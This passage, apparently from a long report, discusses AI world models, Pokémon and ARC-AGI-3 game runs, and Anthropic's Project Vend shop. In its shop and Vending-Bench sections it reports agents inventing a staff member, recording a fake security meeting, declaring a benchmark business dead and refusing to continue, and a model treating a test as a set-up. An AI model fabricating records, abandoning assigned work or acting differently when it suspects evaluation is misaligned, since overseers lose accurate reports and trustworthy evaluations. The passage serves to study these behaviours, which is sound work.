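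Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learnt this only roughly, and calculating gravity requires knowing distances. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers and added some noise to its training inputs. When given 100 past positions, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, it had no long curve to continue, and a probe could read the gravitational force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999.

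A general-purpose network can arrive at something like Newton's law, though probes cannot show that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also found that the ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour the network that represents forces less well. The researchers argue that good prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, and suspect that a curve-fitter would fail on unfamiliar kinds of motion.

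Vafa and colleagues found similarly narrow learning in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they had a network reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learnt enough about the board to make its next move, which was all its training required. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn only what it needs to pass them.

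### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learnt how its environment works. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that even intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can simply look. The agent that repaired the log-in page did something like what Brooks described when it ran the tests to see what would happen.

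Their theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. Let *P* be the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model, in this setting, is an estimate of *P* for every combination of state, action and next state.

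The agent receives goals made of subgoals that it must achieve in order. A goal may offer a choice between two such sequences. The "depth" *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. On every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 would have to achieve it at least 40% of the time.

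Anyone who knows what the agent would choose for these goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or choices. Suppose a command works 80% of the time, and the agent must choose whether to aim for more than *k* successes in 100 runs or at most *k*. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when it is 95. It should switch when *k* is about 80, so we can estimate the command's success rate from where the agent switches. More runs make the estimate more precise, and an agent that fails less often switches closer to the true rate.

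For this command, *P* is 0.8, so 2*P*(1 − *P*) is 0.32. If δ is 0.2, the largest possible error at a depth of 11 is √(0.32 / (10 × 0.8)) = 0.2, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The limit falls to 0.063 at a depth of 101 and to 0.02 at 1,001. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. For an agent with δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.18 at a depth of 101 but 0.057 at 1,001. The limit is less informative for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time and δ is 0.2, the limit at a depth of 101 is about 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might not have learnt that the event happens at all.

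The theorem does not cover an agent concerned only with the next step. At *n* = 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work now, so it would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 60% and 40%. An agent that spends a day fixing whichever error appeared last may be close to this case, even though the work is long.

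The word "contain" in the paper's title means only that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, which is what the theorem shows. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or what the agent knows. Even Ned Block's lookup-table machine would contain a world model in this sense if its table were big enough for these goals. Only experiments such as the teleported taxi can show that a network represents its surroundings and acts on the representation.

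### Do real agents meet the assumptions?

The theorem requires competence at every goal up to the given depth, although the proof uses only *n* carefully chosen ones. If the agent always fails at one of those, then δ = 1 and the formula sets no limit on the error. Real agents have such gaps. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the METR tasks that were close to its time horizon. A high benchmark score can hide these failures because it is an average.

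Richens and colleagues tested whether good average performance might be enough. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learnt to handle deeper goals. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, but the agents' performance was averaged over the kinds of goals that the method needs. A software benchmark usually tests for one outcome per project, such as making the tests pass. Having the agent steer the same project towards many different outcomes would reveal how well it can predict the effects of its actions, but benchmarks don't usually include this.

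Software work also doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions about the environment. A coding agent sees only the files it opens, colleagues may change the code while it works, and nobody can restore a deleted database that had no backup. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and to agents with less general abilities. This covers the unopened files, but not the changes made by colleagues or the permanent loss of data.

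Success on a benchmark falls well short of what the theorem requires. Still, an agent that succeeds at many long and varied software tasks probably encodes a good deal about how software responds to changes. Testers could come closer to the theorem's conditions by giving an agent one website and many goals, some of them odd. They might ask it to repair the log-in page, then to let in everyone except customers with capital letters in their addresses, and then to choose which of two updates would lock out fewer people. An agent that knew only the usual repair would fail the later tasks.

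### Would a world model amount to understanding?

People disagree about this partly because they mean different things by "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for anything from a video generator to a program that predicts the results of actions, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment.

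If understanding something means being able to answer and act correctly when circumstances change, a world model could provide most of that understanding. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good course of action for any well-defined goal without further experience. Beckmann and colleagues apply two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world. The parts of the representation must be related to one another as the parts of the world are, and the system must use this match. Their taxi network meets both conditions. On this view, it has a real though very limited grasp of Manhattan's streets.

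The network can also take a wrong turn even with the right map, because it sometimes loses track of where it is. Similarly, an agent could have an accurate model of how log-in systems work but misidentify which kind it is dealing with. Liu and colleagues instead want a system to grasp the mechanism that produces what it observes. Their ellipse-fitter models orbits very well, but they would not say that it understands them as Newton did.

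Searle would still object that nothing inside the taxi network makes its map a map of Manhattan. The network has never encountered a street, and it would have learnt the same thing from a maze with the same layout, so no probe or intervention could change his mind.

The other two demands are easier to test. If researchers could find where an agent represents that a website ignores capital letters, they could reverse that representation, ask the agent which customers a repair would lock out, and have it make the repair. An agent that used its model of the website would change both its answer and its repair, whereas one that could only describe the fault might change its answer and still make the same repair.

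## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

An agent may know how one world works and still not know what to do in a new one. Games let us compare the two cases. So many online guides cover Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical games from the 1990s, that every large language model's training data includes their maps and puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from 2026 whose designers tried to ensure that nothing in a model's training data would help it play.

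### Claude gets stuck and Gemini finishes

In Pokémon, the player explores a region, catches monsters and trains them to fight. To finish the game, the player must beat eight gym leaders and then a final series of opponents, finding keys and crossing caves along the way. The main story of FireRed, a 2004 remake, takes a person about 25 hours.

Anthropic used Pokémon Red to promote Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and its employee David Hershey streamed the model's attempts live on Twitch. Hershey wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) describes the harness, which gave Claude annotated screenshots, facts from the game's memory, space for notes, a tool for walking to a chosen spot on the screen, and a second copy of Claude that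 criticised the first. By April, Claude had taken about 215,000 actions and made little progress since roughly the 118,000th.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro started Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025 and finished it on 2 May, after 813 hours. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, built the harness during the run and added to it when the model struggled. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the final version of the harness.

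The harness's map probably mattered most. Gemini was bad at reading the Game Boy's screen, so the harness copied information from the game's memory into text. The map recorded every tile Gemini had explored, how often it had been there, and whether the tile was ground, water, a tree the player could cut down or an exit to another area. When Zhang removed the screen images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before.

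The harness replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. Gemini also kept a list of three main goals and several lesser ones. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini reviewed the play and pointed out mistakes. The main copy could also call on two others, one that searched the map for a route, sometimes 150 actions long, and one that solved puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. Zhang added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in a cave called Victory Road and was making slow progress on the rest.

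In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang says he gave only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He then stopped changing the harness and started a second run without interventions, which took 406.5 hours.

Some of Gemini's play is hard to explain as recall. On one sloping road, a delay in the harness trapped the player on a tile that anyone with a normal controller could leave. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini escaped by using a flying move that people normally use for travel. No guide describes this problem, because it cannot arise in the ordinary game.

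At other times, the model's knowledge of Pokémon misled it. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea, which the guard wants in FireRed but which doesn't exist in Blue. For the second run, Zhang told the model to act like a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented some such mistakes, though it may also have kept the model from using correct facts.

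### Later models with less help

Claude took another year to finish Pokémon. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored objects on the floor, including the key card it needed. It spent another 112,000 in a mansion full of switches and barriers. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months, mostly because it failed to recognise the floor switches for the boulders. Opus 4.7 could recognise the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026.

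Hershey had also changed the harness, adding tools for enlarging and saving parts of the screen and removing the critic and some of the visual hints. The model could also press more buttons in one step, so its step count isn't comparable with those of earlier models. The post attributes the victory to many small improvements. Poor vision may not fully explain the earlier failure, since one commenter who watched the runs recalls that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the switch and dismissed it as decoration.

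A later Gemini run, in early 2026, managed without the map and the ready-made helpers, though the model could write its own route-finding programs. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed using screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game.

That result rules out the harness as an explanation for most of the success, but not the guides. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze gave Fable 5 the current screenshot, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. The model earned the first of the eight gym badges in 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Its prompt included an instruction not to rely on remembered Pokémon knowledge, but at turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel", an item that the game did not mention for another 141 turns.

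To find out how much this knowledge was worth, qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, gave the same model and harness a fan-made game from January 2026. It looks like FireRed but has a different story, and its guides were almost certainly missing from the training data. Each run lasted 2,000 turns:

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
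| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

The model kept notes just as diligently in the unfamiliar game, learnt the menus, and won a rematch against an opponent who had beaten it. But it constantly got lost. It walked past a healing centre, and when a quest sent it there five hours later, it couldn't work out where the building was.

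Fable 5 played each game only once, and the fan-made game begins with a harder maze, so the threefold difference is a rough estimate. It still suggests that Fable 5 needed the guides mainly to find its way, a weakness that finishing FireRed would not have revealed.

### Who gets the credit?

Bradshaw worried that with too much help in the harness, "we're hardly even testing the models". But a harness can't play without a model, and the choice of model matters. With Zhang's harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harness matters too. Bradshaw reports that without a refined one, models from three companies had trouble getting out of the first room. Because the victory depends on the model and harness together, it can't be divided into a percentage for each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and height. Testers can still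 measure the difference each makes by changing one and keeping the other the same.

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, offers a case for giving the credit to the whole system. Clark and Chalmers imagine two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside a head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

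They don't extend this to every book on a shelf. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it and trusts it without checking. He also wrote down each fact because he had accepted it.

Gemini's summaries and goals come close to meeting these conditions. The model wrote them, the harness showed them to it on every turn, and the model relied on them even when they contained the imaginary tea. The map is less like Otto's notebook because Gemini never wrote the map's labels. Zhang defends the map with an argument similar to Clark and Chalmers's, saying that people build maps in their heads as they play and that the models of the time could not.

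Some philosophers, including Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reject Clark and Chalmers's argument because they think a tool can help someone think without becoming part of the thinking. But even if the map was part of Gemini's thinking, it was Zhang who saw where the model was failing, worked out what would help and built it. When progress on the boulder puzzles slowed, he realised that a separate copy of the model with nothing else to consider might do better. Gemini might not have finished the game without that piece of problem-solving. Clark and Chalmers's argument is about where thinking takes place, so it gives no reason to credit the agent with Zhang's thinking.

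People also depend on thinking that others have done. Anyone who multiplies two large numbers on paper uses a notation that took mathematicians centuries to develop, and we still say that the person did the calculation. However, that notation works for any such calculation, while the boulder helper was useful for only one kind of puzzle. The more closely a designer fits the help to a task after watching the agent fail, the more credit the designer deserves. Zhang's case is less clear because Gemini wrote most of the instructions for the two helpers. An agent that builds its own tools, as the later Gemini did when it wrote route-finding programs, also deserves credit for them.

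### Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's

Guides in the training data also make it unclear how much credit the agent deserves. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning on Pokémon Red beat the game in February 2025, months before Gemini finished, but nobody would expect that network to do anything else.

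Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with into skill at new tasks. Leaving out the details of his formula, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average of

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" is how much a task differs from what the system has already practised. Suppose two systems that start with the same knowledge become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand. Chollet would call the first much more intelligent, though a test of their final skill would show no difference.

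The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a different measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They say that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write it as

Υ(*π*) = Σ_{*μ* ∈ *E*} 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *μ* is one of these environments, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The Σ means we add up the results for every environment.

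The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Pokémon Red fills a one-megabyte cartridge, or about eight million bits. Even if someone could write the same game in a tenth of the space, its weight would be only about 2^(−800,000), so finishing it would add practically nothing to an agent's score.

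Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language. More importantly, the measure treats knowledge differently from Chollet. An agent that learns slowly loses reward, but one that already knows what to do gets the full reward, with no deduction for what it knew beforehand. Fable 5's memory of FireRed would therefore raise its score on this measure, even though the same memory makes the result less impressive by Chollet's standard.

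### Games without instructions

Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the player can use a few keys or click on a square. The official prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The player has to experiment to find out what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

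The designers built the games only from ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can bump into each other. They used no words, no numbers, and no familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. To check that two games differed enough, they asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed more wins on the easy opening levels. In one public game, random play beats the first level about once in 355 tries.

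For each completed level, the score is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt and *a* is the number the agent used. A cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than the human. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent gets 25%. If the agent needs 100, the formula would give 1%, but testers stop an agent at five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

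This scoring method rewards fast learning more than finishing. An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, while one that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. An agent can also have some success and still score very low. If it beat only the first level of every five-level game, taking five times as many actions as a person, it would score 0.27%.

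In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026) said that people scored 100% and "frontier AI" 0.26%. These figures measure different things, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out. The 100% means that people can solve every game. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* includes data showing that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The private games used for the official scores are harder, so an average person would fall well short of 100%.

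The original standard for *h* was also demanding because it came from the second-best of the ten players. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced it with the median among the players who had completed the level, partly because a lucky early choice could set a standard that skill alone couldn't match. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. In the revised launch results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%.

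### From half a per cent to 100%

At first, ARC Prize refused to include special harnesses in its official results, although it set up the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* for them, where scores are mostly self-reported. In its paper, the foundation cites an experiment as the reason. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first game wasn't among the three the researchers had studied, so the harness helped on at least one new game, even though the foundation concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to new games.

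The models soon improved. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, a record at the time according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI objected that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. With that reasoning kept and older material summarised, the model scored 38.3%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows it solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. (The title's threefold gain is smaller than the gap between 7.8% and 38.3%, so the company may have compared scores on a different set of games.)

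Chollet rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This distinction is useful and fits the earlier point about Zhang, because a designer who has never seen the games cannot have solved part of them for the model. Accepting general settings also makes the test fairer, because a person remembers their reasoning between moves, and an agent that loses its reasoning each time may do badly for lack of memory even if it could solve the puzzle.

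ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its basic harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other uses the developer's own memory settings:

| Model | Date (2026) | Basic harness | Developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
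| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | 100% |

The last score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the memory settings to score 100%. In the foundation's own competition, where entries must run offline, the best system scored 72.6%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the developer's memory settings and maximum reasoning effort, the September model used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Memory mattered more than effort, since Astra scored 96.7% with those settings and its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the basic harness and maximum effort. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, the rules it had discovered and its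 planned moves. In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, it did for itself what Zhang had done for Gemini, writing a maze solver for one game and then adding programs for the game's fights and moving guards as they appeared.

### What a perfect score shows

These scores are much better evidence of learning than a finished game of Pokémon. The official games are private, the rules differ from game to game, and an agent that tried things at random would use far too many actions. The most natural explanation is that Astra worked out how each game behaved and used that to choose its moves. In spring 2026, models still made mistakes like Gemini's search for tea. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three common failures of these models, one of which is mistaking a new game for one known from training.

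However, the test leaves out part of Chollet's own definition. It counts the actions an agent takes inside a game, but not how much it practiced beforehand or how much computing it does between moves. A developer could generate a million games in the same style and train a model on them. The model would then learn each private game quickly because the game would be less unfamiliar.

The foundation argues in its paper that something like this happened to the two earlier versions of the test, which used static puzzles made of coloured grids. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)", although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention colours. In these puzzles 3 does stand for green, so the model's training data must have included such puzzles. There is no comparable evidence about ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders don't know what data the companies used to train their models.

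A model can do well on one kind of new puzzle and badly on another. Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 81.7% on the second, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that scores near 100% on all three may have a more general ability, or its developers may have prepared it for more kinds of puzzle. Testing such a model on qingze's fan-made Pokémon game would help distinguish these explanations, since a model with a general ability to learn new worlds should wander much less.

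ARC Prize says that Astra's results are meaningful progress but that it isn't claiming the model is an artificial general intelligence. The games are small and have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Little of this is true of running a business or looking after a patient. The score also doesn't include cost. Astra scored 99.9%, but its run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

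Some people would reject the test's premise and say that broad, practised skill is a form of intelligence. Psychologists have long distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired, and they usually count both as intelligence. An experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once is drawing on a great deal of training, and it would be odd to count that against her. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't penalise practice either. If an agent had practised almost everything that people need done, it might rarely matter that it learned inefficiently.

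Chollet can accept that such an agent would be extremely useful, but he objects that its developers did much of the adapting to each new task by gathering the data and retraining the model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models do well where the training data cover a subject and a program can check the answers. Where either is missing, as in the fan-made Pokémon game, practice helps less, and the user finds out how well the agent can learn by itself.

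The two views therefore lead people to expect different things on the first day of an unfamiliar job. After that, the difference depends on how quickly developers can supply the missing practice. If targeted training caused the jump from 0.5% to 100% in eight months, they can sometimes do so very quickly, at least when the task is a game with a score.

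## The shop run by Claude and the definitions of agency

A shop also has a score, the money it makes, but its customers can argue with the shopkeeper. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, let a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The system was an agent in the engineers' sense because it was a model running tools in a loop. Whether it was an agent in a richer sense depends on which of the many definitions proposed by philosophers we use, and the shop's history is detailed enough to apply them to.

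### A month of discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its prompt described it as the owner of a vending machine, whose job was to make a profit and who would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, change prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. It could also e-mail the staff of Andon Labs, who stocked the shop for an hourly fee and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

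Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for dangerous ones. But it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where Coke Zero was free. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other people wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss. It also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. When one employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

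The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius mentioned discussing restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave the staff this explanation and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused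 the episode or how Claudius recovered.

The shop did better later in the year, according to Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

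Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved special treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused it. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

The staff could still fool them. Both agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered later, until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. During a vote on the boss's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department supported one choice. Claudius believed it and ended up announcing that a colleague called Mihir was the new chief executive. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who had their own version of the shop, talked the AI running it into buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

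### Vending-Bench

The shop grew out of a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each model $500, a vending machine that cost $2 a day, and up to 2,000 messages in which to order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried it reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

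Many of the breakdowns began with a late delivery. An agent would try to stock the machine on the morning of the promised date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have tried again later. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote an e-mail reporting a cybercrime to the FBI. When the software reminded it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. In another run, OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool requests in words without making them.

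Full memory alone does not explain why the agents failed. Sonnet's agents stopped selling an average of 51 days after their memory filled up, and when Backlund and Petersson gave a smaller model more memory, it did worse.

Later models are much steadier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and customers who demand refunds. The leading models keep using their tools at the same rate throughout the year. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515, and by November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, as cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

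### Beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the assumption that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour it predicts well really does have beliefs and desires. But as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett counts beliefs and desires only when they explain more than a simpler description does. The case for a thermostat having them is therefore little stronger than the case for Yoav Shoham's light switch.

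The simpler descriptions are of little use for a shop agent. Nobody could have predicted Claudius's next message from the billions of numbers in its network. But a belief can explain a lot of an agent's behaviour. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question, 新智元 reports. Its belief that it was in a test helps to explain why it took few risks, although Andon Labs thinks caution only partly explains why it came twelfth.

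Choosing which desire to attribute to Claudius is harder. If it wanted a profit, as its prompt required, it should have taken the $100 for the soft drinks. If it wanted to please whoever was talking to it, the discounts and free gifts make sense. By Dennett's standard, Claudius was therefore an agent most of the time, but its main desire differed from the one in its instructions. On the night of 31 March, hardly any set of beliefs and desires would have predicted what it did next.

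Other philosophers define beliefs and desires as dispositions. Robert Stalnaker defines wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Because each definition relies on the other, we have to test for beliefs and desires together, by asking whether the system's behaviour as a whole looks like that of something acting on beliefs to satisfy desires.

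Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models pass this test. Their main example is Smallville, the simulated town of 25 characters in *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park, O'Brien and colleagues. A GPT-3.5 model controlled each character, and a text file stored what the character had seen. The software picked out the memories that mattered most and prompted the model to draw general conclusions from them, then to plan the character's day. The researchers wrote in the description of one character, Isabella, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited people and decorated the café, the news spread, and five of the twelve characters who had heard about the party came.

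According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the sentence about the party was Isabella's desire, and the sentences in her memory were her beliefs, because they guided her behaviour in the right way. Without the desire, it would be hard to explain how her many conversations were related. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost every theory they consider. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, thinks full belief includes a disposition to have certain experiences, so a system without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer.

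A sentence in the record isn't always a belief or a desire, though. Four of the Smallville characters who missed the party had said they were interested but never planned to go. Claudius announced the end of discounts and then went on giving them. If dispositions are what matter, Claudius didn't firmly intend to stop. So we can't find out what an agent wants just by reading its notes. These cases don't refute Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who require the right behaviour as well as the sentence, and people break their resolutions too.

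### Learning from consequences

Patrick Butlin judges whether a system is an agent by how it learnt to act. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he compares supervised learning, in which a system learns the correct output for each input, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards that depend on how a whole series of actions turns out. Only a reinforcement learning system learns to do things because of what they lead to, and Butlin argues that this makes it an agent. In a later paper, he adds that such a system can act for reasons if it also uses a model of its environment to search ahead.

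A thermostat fails Butlin's condition because it has learnt nothing. A model trained only to predict text would fail too, but developers also train models like Claude with rewards. Rewarding single replies does little to help a model meet the condition, since the model doesn't have to take account of what happens next. Rewarding it for finishing a long programming task helps much more. Claudius probably meets the condition, although outsiders don't know how Anthropic divided the model's training between the two kinds of reward.

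Anthropic never trained Claudius as a shopkeeper, and suspects that training it to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Butlin's account also suggests that this training gave Claudius the goal of pleasing people, which competed with the profit goal in its prompt.

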